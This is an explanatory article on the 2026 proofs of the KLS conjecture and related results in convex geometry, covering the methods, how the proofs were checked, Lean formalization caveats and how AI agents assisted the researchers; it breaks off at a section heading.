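The two bounds meet at n = 2^(2^48), a number with about 85 trillion digits, and version 1's bound is smaller for every larger n. The true constants would move the crossing point, so these figures only illustrate the scale. Version 1 was of no direct use for sampling from a convex body on a computer.

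### Why specialists cared about version 1

The old bound was close to the limit of the old method, stochastic localization. The undated lecture notes *Lecture 4. Further results*, written when the best bound on C_P was log n, explain why this method alone seemed unable to prove the conjecture. The obstacle is the size of the covariance, which measures how uncertain a random point X remains in the worst direction when we observe it only after adding Gaussian noise of variance s.

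The troublesome example has n independent coordinates, each with the exponential distribution shifted to mean 0. If a coordinate is larger than about s, it still has a variance of order s after we see its noisy value. A single coordinate is this large with probability about e^(−s), but at least one of the n coordinates probably is as long as s is at most log n. The largest variance therefore reaches the order of log n.

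But this measure has no bottleneck. Its coordinates are independent, so its Poincaré constant is 4 in every dimension, and the conjecture clearly holds for it. The large covariance is therefore a weakness of the method.

Even with the best covariance control that this example allows, the method would give a bound of order (log n)^(1/4) on ψ_n. The lecture notes describe this as the apparent limit of the framework and say that "going below this mark would have to rely on different arguments". Letwin reached that order in July 2026. Any further improvement would have been interesting, and version 1 made a very large one. Geometers cared much less about the bound's numerical values at realistic dimensions than about whether any growth with n was necessary.

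Version 1 wasn't the only argument to pass the mark. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan mention an earlier one of their own, based on a different construction, that bounded ψ_n by the fourth root of the iterated logarithm. With constants set to 1, that is about 1.5 at n = 10^80, compared with 4^5 = 1,024 for version 1. But version 1's criterion had the advantage that it could be separated from the recursion. Anyone who could bound R by another method could discard the recursion, along with its factor of 16 per round, and the three geometers did so within days.

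### How version 2 removed the last dependence on n

Song and Zhang kept the recursion but made it more efficient. In version 1, every round could lose the same factor, so the total loss grew with the number of rounds. According to Darth Sahara's summary, the errors in version 2 shrink from one round to the next.

A made-up example shows how this keeps the total bounded. Suppose round k multiplies the bound by 1 + 2^(−k) instead of 16. The factors are 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, and their product stays below 2.39 however many rounds there are. The number of rounds still increases with n, but extremely slowly, and the extra rounds barely increase the total. A constant factor per round, even one as small as 1.01, would eventually push the total past any fixed number.

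Because the total is bounded, log* n drops out of the result, leaving only universal constants. The abstract of version 2 of Song and Zhang's paper doesn't give the constants' values.

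## How did specialists rework the proof?

Specialists responded to the KLS result mainly by writing their own mathematics. Within days of version 1 of the original paper, Bizeul and colleagues replaced Song and Zhang's recursion with a direct argument. Their paper is 32 pages long, compared with 140 for version 2 of the original. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan found a third proof, with an explicit constant. By November, specialists had also found that the proofs share a bound on cumulants of every order.

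### The third-moment bound

The cumulants of a random point X in n dimensions are the derivatives at zero of log M(z), where M(z) is the average of e^(z·X). The order-1 cumulant is the mean and the order-2 is the covariance. If X has mean zero, the order-3 cumulant is the table of averages E[X_i X_j X_k], which has n³ entries. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero beyond order 2, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

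Bizeul and colleagues start from a bound at order 3. For every isotropic log-concave X and every vector u,

|E ⟨X,u⟩ X⊗X|² ≤ 8|u|².

Here ⟨X,u⟩ is the dot product, X⊗X is the n-by-n table with entries X_i X_j, and the bars around a table mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The left side involves a sum over n² entries, so it could easily have grown with the dimension.

The derivation is short if one accepts Letwin's July theorem, which implies that Var⟨MX,X⟩ ≤ 8|M|² for every symmetric matrix M. Let H be the matrix E ⟨X,u⟩ X⊗X. Then |H|² is the covariance of ⟨X,u⟩ and ⟨HX,X⟩, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. The first standard deviation is |u| and the second is at most √8·|H|, so |H|² ≤ √8·|u|·|H|. Cancelling |H| and squaring gives the bound |H|² ≤ 8|u|².

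The difficult part is proving the theorem on quadratic functions. According to Klartag and Lehec, Chen and Klartag's method for this uses optimal transport, the study of efficient ways to move one distribution onto another. The method represents X as ∇φ(Y), where φ is a convex function and Y is a random point with density e^(−φ), and then estimates the second derivatives of φ.

The geometers extend the bound to all orders. Let κ_m(u) be the table of order-m cumulants with one of its m slots filled by a unit vector u. They prove that a universal constant K exists for which

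|κ_m(u)|² ≤ K^(m−1) · ((m−1)!)²

for every m ≥ 2 and every isotropic log-concave measure in any dimension. Factorial growth is unavoidable, because the order-m cumulant of the one-sided exponential distribution is exactly (m−1)!. What the theorem rules out is a measure that exceeds this example by more than a factor of √K per order.

### Stochastic localization

The proof of the cumulant theorem uses stochastic localization, the random process that Eldan introduced in 2012. Klartag and Lehec describe it as a problem of guessing a hidden point from noisy data. Draw X from the measure μ and hide it. At time t, observe

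θ_t = tX + W_t,

where W_t is Brownian motion, a random path whose position at time t is Gaussian with variance t in every direction. The signal grows like t and the noise only like √t, so the observation reveals more and more about X.

Let μ_t be the distribution of X given everything observed up to time t. Its density relative to μ is proportional to

exp(θ_t·x − t|x|²/2).

The linear term is an exponential tilt in a random direction, and the quadratic term is the Gaussian factor that builds up over time. At time 0 nothing is known, so μ_t equals μ. As t grows, μ_t concentrates around a single point. For example, if μ is the standard Gaussian on a line, μ_t is a Gaussian with variance 1/(1+t).

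The random changes cancel on average, so the expected future value of any μ_t-average equals its current value. The measure μ_t also stays log-concave, because adding a convex quadratic to V leaves it convex. After a shift and a linear stretch, μ_t is therefore another isotropic log-concave measure, so any bound that holds for all such measures holds for μ_t at every moment.

Lee and Vempala popularized the version with tX + W_t. Bizeul and colleagues use Eldan's original version, in which the noise adapts to the current shape of μ_t. Its advantage is that the average covariance at time t is exactly e^(−t) times the identity, so on average μ_t shrinks at the same known rate in every direction.

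### From one order to the next

As the process changes μ_t, the order-(m+1) cumulant gives the random part of the change in the order-m cumulant.

Random changes raise the average of a square. If a number a moves to a+1 or a−1 with equal probability, its average stays at a, but the average of its square rises from a² to a²+1. In the same way, the squared order-(m+1) cumulant pushes up the squared order-m cumulant. But the order-m cumulant goes to zero as μ_t shrinks to a point, so the total upward push over all time can't be large. A bound at order m therefore gives a bound at order m+1.

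To make this precise, let E_m(t) be the expected value of |κ_m(u)|² for μ_t, with lengths rescaled by the covariance at time t. The geometers prove that

E_m(0) + ½ ∫ E_(m+1)(t) dt ≤ C·m² ∫ E_m(t) dt + cross terms,

where both integrals run over all t ≥ 0. The third-moment bound gives E_3(t) ≤ 8e^(−t), whose integral is 8. At m = 3 there are no cross terms, and the proof allows a factor of 68 in place of C·m². The integral of E_4 is therefore at most 2 · 68 · 8 = 1,088. This number goes into the inequality for m = 4, which bounds the fourth cumulants of the original measure as well as the integral of E_5, and so on through every order.

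The cross terms are products of two lower-order cumulants. Their sum could be too large because the number of ways to split m indices into two groups grows exponentially with m, but the factorials in the theorem compensate for this. With b_m = K^(m−1)·((m−1)!)², all the splits with a given group size together contribute at most a constant times √b_m. There are only m−3 group sizes, so the cross terms add a factor that grows linearly in m, which a large enough K offsets.

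Bizeul and colleagues don't give a value for K, but following their constants through shows that K = 144 is enough.

### Turning a function into a coordinate

The Song–Zhang criterion requires the tables T_d f of tilt-average derivatives to grow at most geometrically with d, at the same rate R for every function f, so a bound on the cumulants of X is not enough.

For a linear function f(x) = ⟨v,x⟩, the cumulant theorem bounds T_d f directly. The tilt-average of f is the derivative of log M(z) in the direction v, so T_d f is the order-(d+1) cumulant with one slot filled by v, divided by d!.

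For other functions, the geometers use a construction they call suspension. They build a random point in a larger space, where f is, more or less, one of the point's coordinates. In that space f is linear, so the easy case applies.

Simply adding f(X) to X as an extra coordinate doesn't work, because the points (X, f(X)) lie on a curved surface and their distribution is not log-concave. So Bizeul and colleagues take N independent copies X_1, …, X_N of X and add the single coordinate

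S = [ (f(X_1) + … + f(X_N))/√N + η ] / σ.

Here η is independent noise with the two-sided exponential density (β/2)e^(−β|s|), and σ scales the variance of S to 1. The noise gives the surface some thickness. Dividing by √N makes each copy bend the surface √N times less than f alone would. Once N is large enough, the convexity of V in each copy outweighs the remaining bending, and the joint distribution of S and all the copies is log-concave. It is also isotropic if f has mean 0 and norm 1 and is uncorrelated with the coordinates.

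N may have to be very large, because it must satisfy β·B/√N ≤ a, where B bounds the second derivatives of f and a is the lowest curvature of V. For example, if β = 10, B = 1 and a = 0.01, N must be at least 1,000,000. If the original measure has 1,000 dimensions, the new one then has at least 1,000,000,001.

This step does not weaken the bound, because the cumulant theorem has the same constant in every dimension. A cumulant bound that grew with the dimension, however slowly, would fail here, because the curvature a can be arbitrarily close to zero and N may therefore need to be arbitrarily large.

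The last part of the construction is a count. A mixed cumulant measures the joint dependence of several random variables, and with two variables it is their covariance. Because the copies are independent, the mixed cumulant of S with d other coordinates is zero unless all d belong to the same copy. In that case it is an entry of T_d f multiplied by d!/(σ√N). Squaring and adding over the N copies removes N altogether, and the total is

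(d!)² · |T_d f|² / σ².

The cumulant theorem bounds this by K^d·(d!)², so the factorials cancel. As β grows, the noise vanishes and σ falls to 1, which gives |T_d f|² ≤ K^d. Allowing f to have a linear part and any norm introduces a factor of 2, so in general |T_d f|² ≤ 2K^d·‖f‖².

The criterion therefore applies with R = √(2K), or about 17 if K = 144. This R doesn't depend on n, so neither does the resulting bound on C_P, and the KLS conjecture follows.

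### What the shorter proof leaves out

Bizeul and colleagues keep Song and Zhang's criterion but drop the recursion, so they don't have to keep losses bounded over successive rounds. They go through the orders once, from 3 upwards, and apply the criterion once.

Both papers still use the same intermediate estimate, an exponential bound on the size of T_d f. Li and Zadik locate it in the eighth and ninth sections of Song and Zhang's paper, where the equation numbers are above 200. The geometers reach their version at equation 107.

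The page counts exaggerate the difference somewhat. Bizeul and colleagues quote the third-moment bound, which they describe as "a difficult theorem", from earlier papers, so part of their proof is in those papers. They also had version 1 to work from and knew exactly which estimate they needed. Still, a specialist can read 32 pages with a single induction much more easily than 140 pages with a recursion, and the suspension construction may be useful for other problems in which a bound holds in every dimension.

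### A third proof, with an explicit constant

The geometers' theorem has an unspecified constant. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that C_P ≤ 25 for every isotropic log-concave measure.

An October version of their paper used stochastic localization and a long induction on the degree of polynomials, with one argument for degrees up to 10 million and another for higher degrees. Its explicit bound on C_P was 1 + 2·10^16. The version of 10 November uses no random process, and its bound is smaller by a factor of almost a quadrillion.

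The new version treats the Poincaré inequality as a statement about integration. Integrating a function's gradient recovers the function, with the constant of integration chosen to make its mean zero. If the function's norm is always at most A times the norm of its gradient, then the Poincaré constant C_P is at most A². A constant of 25 corresponds to A = 5.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan first start with a constant and integrate repeatedly. On a line, this produces the scaled Appell polynomials from the Song–Zhang criterion. They aim to show that the norms of these polynomials grow at most geometrically with the degree.

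They do this by fixing the dimension and degree, then choosing an isotropic log-concave measure and a test function that together maximize the quantity they want to bound. Such a pair exists because the isotropic log-concave measures in a fixed dimension form a compact class. At the maximum, no small change to the measure or the function can increase the quantity, and each kind of change gives an inequality.

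They change the measure by multiplying its density by exp(θ·x − s|x|²/2) for small θ and s, the same factor as in stochastic localization. In effect, they apply one infinitesimal step of that process to the worst measure, whereas the geometers follow an arbitrary measure for all time. The step introduces a cumulant of higher order than the induction has reached. The condition on the test function controls that term, leaving an explicit inequality between numbers.

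A sharper use of third moments helps keep the constant small. Alongside the bound with constant 8, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a related two-index inequality with constant 4. In one dimension, this becomes (E X³)² ≤ 4 for a centred log-concave X with variance 1. The one-sided exponential distribution has E X³ = 2 after centring, so the constant 4 can't be improved.

The bounds so far cover only what one gets by integrating constants, while the Poincaré inequality concerns every gradient. Extending them is harder in several dimensions because not every vector field is a gradient. In the plane, for instance, the field (−y, x) circulates around the origin and is not the gradient of any function. When one works with high-order derivatives, the natural inverse operations can introduce a circulating part of this kind. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan separate it off with a Helmholtz–Hodge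 decomposition, which splits a field into a gradient-like part and a remainder orthogonal to it. They show that the remainder's effect on the bound doesn't grow with the order of the derivatives, which extends the bound from constants to all gradients.

### How much room is left below 25?

Products of the one-sided exponential distribution have C_P = 4 in every dimension, so the best universal constant lies somewhere between 4 and 25.

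That range is narrow by the standards of the subject. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) quotes a classical bound of C_P ≤ 12 for variance 1 on a line, which Sergey Bobkov proved in 1999. The new bound for all dimensions is only about twice as large.

The gap looks even smaller on the scale of distance, where concentration depends on the square root of C_P, because the square roots of the two bounds are 2 and 5. For the KLS constant, the upper bound of 25 and the inequality ψ² ≤ π·C_P give ψ_n ≤ 8.9, while the isotropic cube shows that ψ_n is at least 1.73. The exponential distribution has a ψ of only 1, so it is not the extreme case for this constant.

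An explicit constant also allows a fairer comparison with the older bounds. If the unspecified constant in Letwin's √log n bound from July were 1, that bound would stay below 25 until n passed about 10^271. It might therefore be numerically as good as the theorem that superseded it for any dimension that could occur in a computation, but nobody can tell without knowing the constant.

### Bodies with mirror symmetry

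Mikulincer and Zadik had used a method unrelated to cumulants to prove the conjecture for unconditional measures, which are unchanged when any coordinate changes sign. The cube and the two-sided exponential distribution are unconditional, but a simplex is not.

In 2009, Klartag proved the best earlier bound that used the symmetry. He showed that C_P ≤ C·R² for an unconditional body inside the cube [−R, R]^n. An isotropic body has almost all its mass in a cube with R of order log n, so this gave a bound of order (log n)².

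Both arguments rely on the symmetry of the function f for which the Poincaré inequality is tightest. Earlier work had shown that f can be taken to be odd in one coordinate x_i, meaning that it changes sign with x_i, and even in all the others. Mikulincer and Zadik add a term to the operator L whose smallest positive eigenvalue is 1/C_P. For each coordinate, the term takes the difference between f and its mirror image and divides it by the square of that coordinate. It vanishes for coordinates in which f is even. For the odd coordinate it adds a positive amount, half the average of f²/x_i², which helps to keep the eigenvalue away from zero. Charles Dunkl introduced operators of this type in 1989 to study functions on spheres with reflection symmetries.

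The division by x_i² causes trouble near x_i = 0. Mikulincer and Zadik deal with this by stretching each coordinate near zero, so that less mass lies there. The map from the stretched measure back to the original never increases distances, so the original's Poincaré constant is at most that of the stretched measure.

They stretch the measure by an amount that depends on a scale S. They show that when S² is at least the largest variance of the stretched measure, its Poincaré constant is either greater than S²/3 or at most a fixed multiple of that variance. The variance is at most 14·S^(2/3), so the two ranges are far apart when S is large. They then choose S to exclude the upper range, which leaves a bound independent of the dimension. The stretched measure is never log-concave, even though the theorem is about log-concave measures.

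Mikulincer and Zadik did a rough check and found that their constant is about 10^12. They add that preliminary AI-assisted calculations suggest a bound of 8 or less. The constant must be at least 2, as the two-sided exponential distribution shows. (The lower bound of 4 doesn't apply, because the one-sided exponential isn't symmetric.) The general theorem now gives 25 for unconditional measures too, so the original estimate is no longer competitive. A bound of 8 would be competitive, and a method that exploits the symmetry seems a natural way to prove it. It is much less clear how such a method could help with a simplex, which has no such symmetry.

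### What the November papers did with the theorem

Klartag and Lehec's note on slicing contains the clearest short statement of what the three general proofs share. Let κ_m be the largest value of |κ_m(u)| over unit vectors u. Klartag and Lehec observe that all three papers establish, in different forms, the bound

κ_m ≤ (Cm)^m for every m ≥ 2

for isotropic log-concave measures, and use it to bound C_P. Li and Zadik reach the same conclusion. In their account, Song and Zhang apply the cumulant bounds recursively, while Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use them more directly.

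Specialists had the case m = 3 in July, which led to a √log n bound with the existing methods. The October advance controlled all the higher orders and provided a way to convert that control into a Poincaré inequality.

The note doesn't use the KLS theorem. In it, Klartag and Lehec prove the slicing conjecture in only a few pages, using just the case m = 3. The conjecture is equivalent to a universal upper bound on the isotropic constant L_K. For an n-dimensional convex body K in isotropic position, L_K is 1/|K|^(1/n), where |K| is the volume, so the bound means that the volume can't be too small.

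Their argument runs the process tX + W_t on the body K and follows the mean of μ_t. This mean always lies inside K, so its entropy is at most log|K|. Its entropy also can't be too low, because the noise in the observation spreads the mean out and the third-moment bound keeps the covariance of μ_t from shrinking too fast. The covariance's expected log-determinant is at least −5nt. Setting t = 1/10 gives L_K ≤ √(5/π), about 1.26, and a refinement lowers this to 1.163.

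Klartag and Lehec's bound of 1.26 on L_K is about 3.4 times the optimal value for large n. L_K is 0.289 for the cube and approaches 1/e, about 0.368, for simplices in high dimensions. OpenAI's October release includes a proof that the simplex has the largest L_K, which Klartag and Lehec cite but do not use. The appeal of their bound is its short proof. Earlier proofs of slicing used deep results about covering convex bodies with ellipsoids, or closely related volume inequalities, and the new one needs neither.

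Li and Zadik translate the KLS conjecture into a question from statistics. Suppose a statistician sees Y = √t·X + G, where G is standard Gaussian noise, and wants to estimate f(X). The smallest possible mean squared error is called the MMSE. For a log-concave measure, C_P ≤ C holds exactly when

MMSE ≥ Var f(X) / (1 + Ct)

for every function f and every t > 0. For a Gaussian X on a line and f(x) = x, the two sides are equal with C = 1.

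If a dumbbell's two lumps are far apart, a noisy observation of X is enough to tell which lump X is in. When f records the lump, the error in estimating f(X) is therefore nearly zero although the variance of f(X) is not, so C must be huge. In an isotropic convex body, by contrast, with C = 25 and t = 1, the noise always leaves at least 1/26 of the variance of f(X) unexplained, for any f and in any number of dimensions.

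Researchers who study the limits of statistical algorithms also bound such errors, often for estimators that are polynomials in Y of degree at most D. Tselil Schramm and Alexander Wein showed how to bound the error of these estimators using mixed cumulants of f(X) with the coordinates of X. These cumulants are the entries of T_d f up to a factor of d!, so the quantities in the KLS proofs were already familiar in another field.

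Li and Zadik explain that putting the new cumulant bounds directly into the Schramm–Wein method doesn't give an estimate that holds for all D at once. They instead use a more flexible method by Youngtak Sohn and Wein, which requires an auxiliary object called a certificate. A slight change to the last part of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's argument supplies these certificates, and the KLS conjecture follows.

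This is more a new reading of the third proof than a fourth proof, since it takes the cumulant bounds from the existing papers. The statistical approach also yields some independent results. In the same paper, Li and Zadik recover Lee and Vempala's bound of order √n on C_P by comparing Y with pure noise at a single noise level, without needles or stochastic localization. Their log-Sobolev bound needs only a bound on the KLS constant that grows more slowly than every positive power of n, which Chen had proved in 2020.

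*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, a November 2026 paper on how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy data smoothly, could have used the October theorem but still describes a dimension-free bound on C_P as unknown for general isotropic log-concave measures. It relies on Klartag's 2023 estimate, which Letwin had already improved in July, so its result for data from these measures carries an extra factor of log d, where d is the dimension. For special classes with a known dimension-free bound, such as products of one-dimensional log-concave measures, the paper uses that bound instead and the factor disappears. The October theorem allows the same substitution for every log-concave measure.

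## How was the proof checked?

By November 2026 the KLS theorem had three proofs, and specialists had reworked the key step of one and the last step of another. So the theorem would probably still hold even if one paper contained an error. Microsoft also cites a formal proof in Lean, according to Darth Sahara, but few details of it are public.

### Rewriting the key theorem

Bizeul and colleagues wrote out a full proof of the Song–Zhang criterion rather than only citing it. Rewriting an argument is a good way to find gaps and hidden assumptions, because the new author has to justify every step. It is less likely to expose an error in an older result that both versions cite.

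Some of that work covers details that a hurried author might skip. The proof of the criterion repeatedly integrates by parts over all of n-dimensional space, which is valid only if the boundary terms vanish far from the origin. The geometers therefore work with functions that, like all their derivatives, grow no faster than a polynomial, and with densities that decay at least as fast as a Gaussian. They multiply by a cutoff function, equal to 1 inside a ball of radius R and 0 outside radius 2R, and show that the resulting error vanishes as R grows. They also show that this class of functions contains the one for which the Poincaré inequality is tightest, and that solving the equations in the proof always gives another function in the class.

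The uniform distribution on a convex body doesn't meet these conditions, since its density drops abruptly to zero at the boundary. The geometers therefore add Gaussian noise of small variance ε and then multiply the density by e^(−δ|x|²/2). The new V has curvature between δ and δ + 1/ε. The bound on C_P depends on neither number, so it still holds when both go to zero.

This rewriting covers one theorem from version 1 of Song and Zhang's paper, but not the recursion that removes the last dependence on n in version 2. Li and Zadik note that Song and Zhang's approach is recursive, but they rework a different proof. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the theorem than for every line of the 140-page paper.

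### How independent are the three proofs?

A second proof can expose an error that every reader of the first has missed, as long as it doesn't use the faulty step.

Song and Zhang's proof and the geometers' proof both use the criterion, so both would fail if it were false. The geometers' version only guards against mistakes in Song and Zhang's write-up. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's paper is the most useful cross-check of the three because it doesn't use the criterion. It gets from polynomials to the Poincaré inequality by comparing integration operators instead.

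All three proofs bound cumulants of every order, but this overlap is less worrying because the teams establish the bounds by different methods. The bounds also follow from the KLS conjecture, by the easy converse to the criterion, so any correct proof of the conjecture would imply them.

A more serious shared dependency is Letwin's July theorem on the variance of quadratic functions. Both the geometers and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan start from it. Bizeul's own third-moment bound provides some backup, with a constant of 16 where Letwin's theorem gives 8. The geometers need only some universal constant, so 16 would do. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use the 8 to reach C_P ≤ 25, and a larger constant would probably raise that number. But Letwin and Bizeul both built on Chen and Klartag's method, so a basic flaw in that method would affect at least two of the three KLS proofs.

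The team behind the third proof says it verified all the arguments, and it thanks Yuansi Chen, who proved the 2020 bound, for comments on an earlier version. The team's October and November arguments also differ enough to count as two ways of reaching a dimension-free bound. Li and Zadik then reworked the last part of the November argument in statistical terms, but they assumed the cumulant bounds.

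Because this proof has explicit constants, a reader can also test it on a known distribution. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan bound the squared norms of the scaled Appell polynomials, which come from repeatedly integrating a constant. For the one-sided exponential distribution, shifted to mean 0, the exact squared norm in degree d is the binomial coefficient 2d−2 choose d−1.

| Degree | Exact squared norm, exponential distribution | Upper bound in the third proof |
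|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 30.25 |
| 4 | 20 | about 675 |

The first two bounds are exact for this distribution, and the others hold by a wide margin. A test like this would reveal a bound that fails for a familiar measure, but it can't show that a bound holds for every measure.

All three teams also used language models, so a mistake that such models tend to make could in principle appear in more than one proof. Careful reading by people is the main protection against that. Klartag and Lehec, who had proved the slicing and thin-shell conjectures, are about as well qualified to do it as anyone.

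### What is known about the Lean formalization?

In a news item on iXBT, Darth Sahara mentions the formalization in half a sentence as additional support for the result, without saying who made it, which proof it follows, which theorem it states or where to download the code. Authors often link to code in the comments field of an arXiv record, but Song and Zhang's gives only the page count. Klartag and Lehec's November note cites all three papers on the general conjecture but no formal proof.

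The phrase "formalization in Lean 4" could mean that someone formalized only the criterion, a whole proof that assumes some earlier theorems, or a whole proof built up from Mathlib, Lean's main library of checked mathematics. The last would be a big project. The geometers' proof needs a theory of random processes driven by Brownian motion. The November version of the third proof avoids such processes, so it might be the easiest to formalize, but it still needs Letwin's theorem, which relies on the existence and smoothness of solutions to the Monge–Ampère equation, a difficult nonlinear equation. Someone formalizing the proof quickly might be tempted to assume that result rather than prove it.

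Some of the groundwork already existed in Lean. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a library with Poincaré inequalities in a general setting and the Brascamp–Lieb inequality for log-concave measures. Brascamp–Lieb gives C_P ≤ 1/a when V has curvature at least a, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use it as a preliminary estimate. The bound becomes useless as a approaches zero, which is the case a KLS proof has to handle.

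In an earlier attempt in April 2026, an automated pipeline that turns ordinary mathematics into Lean 4 could neither prove nor disprove the conjecture, according to *Empirical Investigation of an Open Conjecture* (2026). The pipeline ran numerical experiments instead and returned the verdict "Empirically Supported".

### What does a Lean check settle?

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. It catches sign errors, missing cases and false lemmas. It would be especially useful for a long recursion like Song and Zhang's, where a human reader must track many small losses.

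Code that Lean accepts can still rest on unproved assumptions. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add new axioms, but Lean can list the axioms and any "sorry" a theorem depends on. For example, Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a formalization of a disproof by L. Alpöge, depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry". If the KLS code assumed Letwin's theorem as an axiom, the theorem would appear in such a list. If the code instead made it a hypothesis of the final result, a reader would find the assumption only in that result's statement.

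Someone also has to run the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, describes compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent for the purpose. The post also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, though such bugs are a much smaller worry than a wrong statement.

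Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that, for natural numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

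Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, made the same point on 9 October in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. Commelin said that nobody can establish the match automatically and that "it needs human experts to read the Lean code". Commelin was talking about OpenAI's October release, 12 days before Microsoft's announcement, and not about KLS. Commelin added that some of OpenAI's formalizations appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers claimed, or only parts of them, but said this was not something Commelin had personally confirmed. Xena later reported that of about 290 results with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

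Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalizations, carries a similar warning. The kernel has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers and that the collection correctly states the major theorems it cites.

### Reading a formal KLS statement

For some theorems, this reading takes a great deal of work. Xena reports that stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. KLS should be much easier, since Mathlib already has probability measures, convex functions, variances and derivatives. An expert could probably read the whole statement in one sitting.

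Reviewers need to look for mistakes that make the theorem too easy, because a weakened statement may still have a valid proof. If a mistake makes the statement false, nobody will be able to prove it.

| Part of the statement | What it should say | How it could become too weak |
|---|---|---|
| The constant C | One C works for every dimension and every measure | If C may depend on n, Kannan and colleagues proved it in 1995 |
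| Log-concave | The density is e^(−V), and V may be infinite | If V must be finite, the theorem leaves out every convex body |
| Isotropic | Mean 0, variance 1 in every direction, no correlations | If no measure can meet the conditions, the theorem is true but empty |
| Test functions f | All smooth or locally Lipschitz functions with finite variance | If f must be linear, C = 1 works and there is nothing to prove |
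| Size of the gradient | Ordinary Euclidean length | Another way of measuring length can weaken the bound by a factor of up to n |

Two of these mistakes are easy to make because of Lean's conventions. Lean gives every expression a value, and it sets the logarithm of 0 to 0. A definition of a log-concave density as one whose logarithm is concave on the whole space would therefore wrongly exclude the uniform distribution on a cube. Lean's logarithm of that density is negative inside the cube and 0 outside it, so it isn't concave.

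The gradient is a subtler case. When Lean treats a point as a list of coordinates, it takes the largest absolute coordinate as the point's length. It then measures a derivative by the sum of the absolute slopes, and in n dimensions the square of that sum can be n times the squared Euclidean length. An inequality with this larger quantity on the right could hold even if KLS were false.

A reader should also check which form of the conjecture the code states. Song and Zhang's abstract gives one bound on ψ_n, which is about cuts, and another on C_P. A formal proof of the bound on C_P wouldn't cover the bound on ψ_n unless the code also formalized the theorem that connects them.

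A public record would answer most of these questions. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* stores a fixed version of each project and publishes the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the reviewer's comments. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported that the Lean community announced in November that it had "full confidence" in the proof. No comparable announcement about KLS seems to exist, though this matters less because KLS has more than one proof. The formalization would be most valuable if it covered version 2 of Song and Zhang's paper, since the other teams had little reason to check its recursion line by line.

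### Errors, journals and later papers

Nobody appears to have reported an error in any of the three general proofs. Readers were looking for errors in AI-assisted mathematics at the time, and OpenAI withdrew three of its papers over a misplaced minus sign within three days of its October release.

In late October, Song and Zhang's arXiv record showed no revision after 4 October and no journal reference. Klartag and Lehec still cited version 2 in November, and they listed all three papers as preprints. Papers a few weeks old are normally still preprints. Lee and Vempala posted their √n bound in 2016, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan cite it with a publication date of 2024. Bizeul's paper on the slicing problem, posted in January 2025, was still awaiting publication in November 2026.

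Specialists have commented on the proofs mostly in their own papers, where they treat KLS as a theorem. Klartag and Lehec write that three works "resolved" it and describe Letwin's July bound as superseded. They wrote one of the three works, so they are not neutral judges. Li and Zadik, who wrote none of them, say the three papers "established" the dimension-free bound.

Both pairs express reservations about results from OpenAI's release that they don't express about the KLS proof. Klartag and Lehec decline to assess OpenAI's proof about the isotropic constant of the simplex, and Li and Zadik say they haven't verified OpenAI's proof of Bizeul's log-Sobolev conjecture.

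## What did the AI do, and what did the people do?

All three teams that proved the KLS conjecture used language models, but they divide the credit very differently. Microsoft says AI agents helped two researchers who had the decisive idea themselves. The three geometers write that ChatGPT found most of their proof. The third team's account falls between these two, with the researchers usually proposing a strategy and the models helping to carry it out.

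### Microsoft's account

Darth Sahara, who summarized Microsoft's post for iXBT, reports that Song and Zhang ran several AI agents in parallel on different approaches. The researchers assessed the intermediate results, dropped failing ideas and chose which others to develop. They went through more than 100 approaches before one led to a proof.

The agents searched for ideas, checked intermediate reasoning, and did long calculations. Some of these involved high-order tensors (tables with many indices), such as those in the Song–Zhang criterion. Such calculations are tedious for a person because one misplaced index can invalidate pages of algebra. The agents also helped find promising criteria, one of which became the basis of the proof.

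According to the same summary, people took the key mathematical step by seeing that they could apply the criterion recursively. They also worked out the final estimate of the errors. Microsoft attributes the proof overall to the combination of the agents' abilities and the researchers' mathematical intuition.

The figure of 100 approaches is hard to interpret. An approach could be a week's work on a new inequality, or a paragraph that an agent gave up on after a few minutes. Running agents in parallel also makes it easy to reach a large count. The figure does suggest that the agents didn't find the criterion right away and that somebody had to pick it out from many worse ideas.

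It is also unclear who first wrote down the criterion. Darth Sahara writes only that AI helped to find it, which could mean that an agent proposed the whole theorem or that it did the algebra for a theorem Song or Zhang had already guessed.

The agents probably also did much of the writing, judging by how quickly the paper grew. Song and Zhang submitted version 2 less than 83 hours after version 1. If length is roughly proportional to the size of the source files, version 1 had about 40 pages and version 2 added about 100 more. Two people could hardly write that much mathematics so quickly on their own, though they may have started on the longer version before submitting the shorter one.

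The paper's abstract doesn't mention that AI played a part, and neither do the opening paragraphs of Zhang's post. Microsoft was hardly hiding AI's role, however, since it lists the post under artificial intelligence as well as mathematics.

### What ChatGPT did for the geometers

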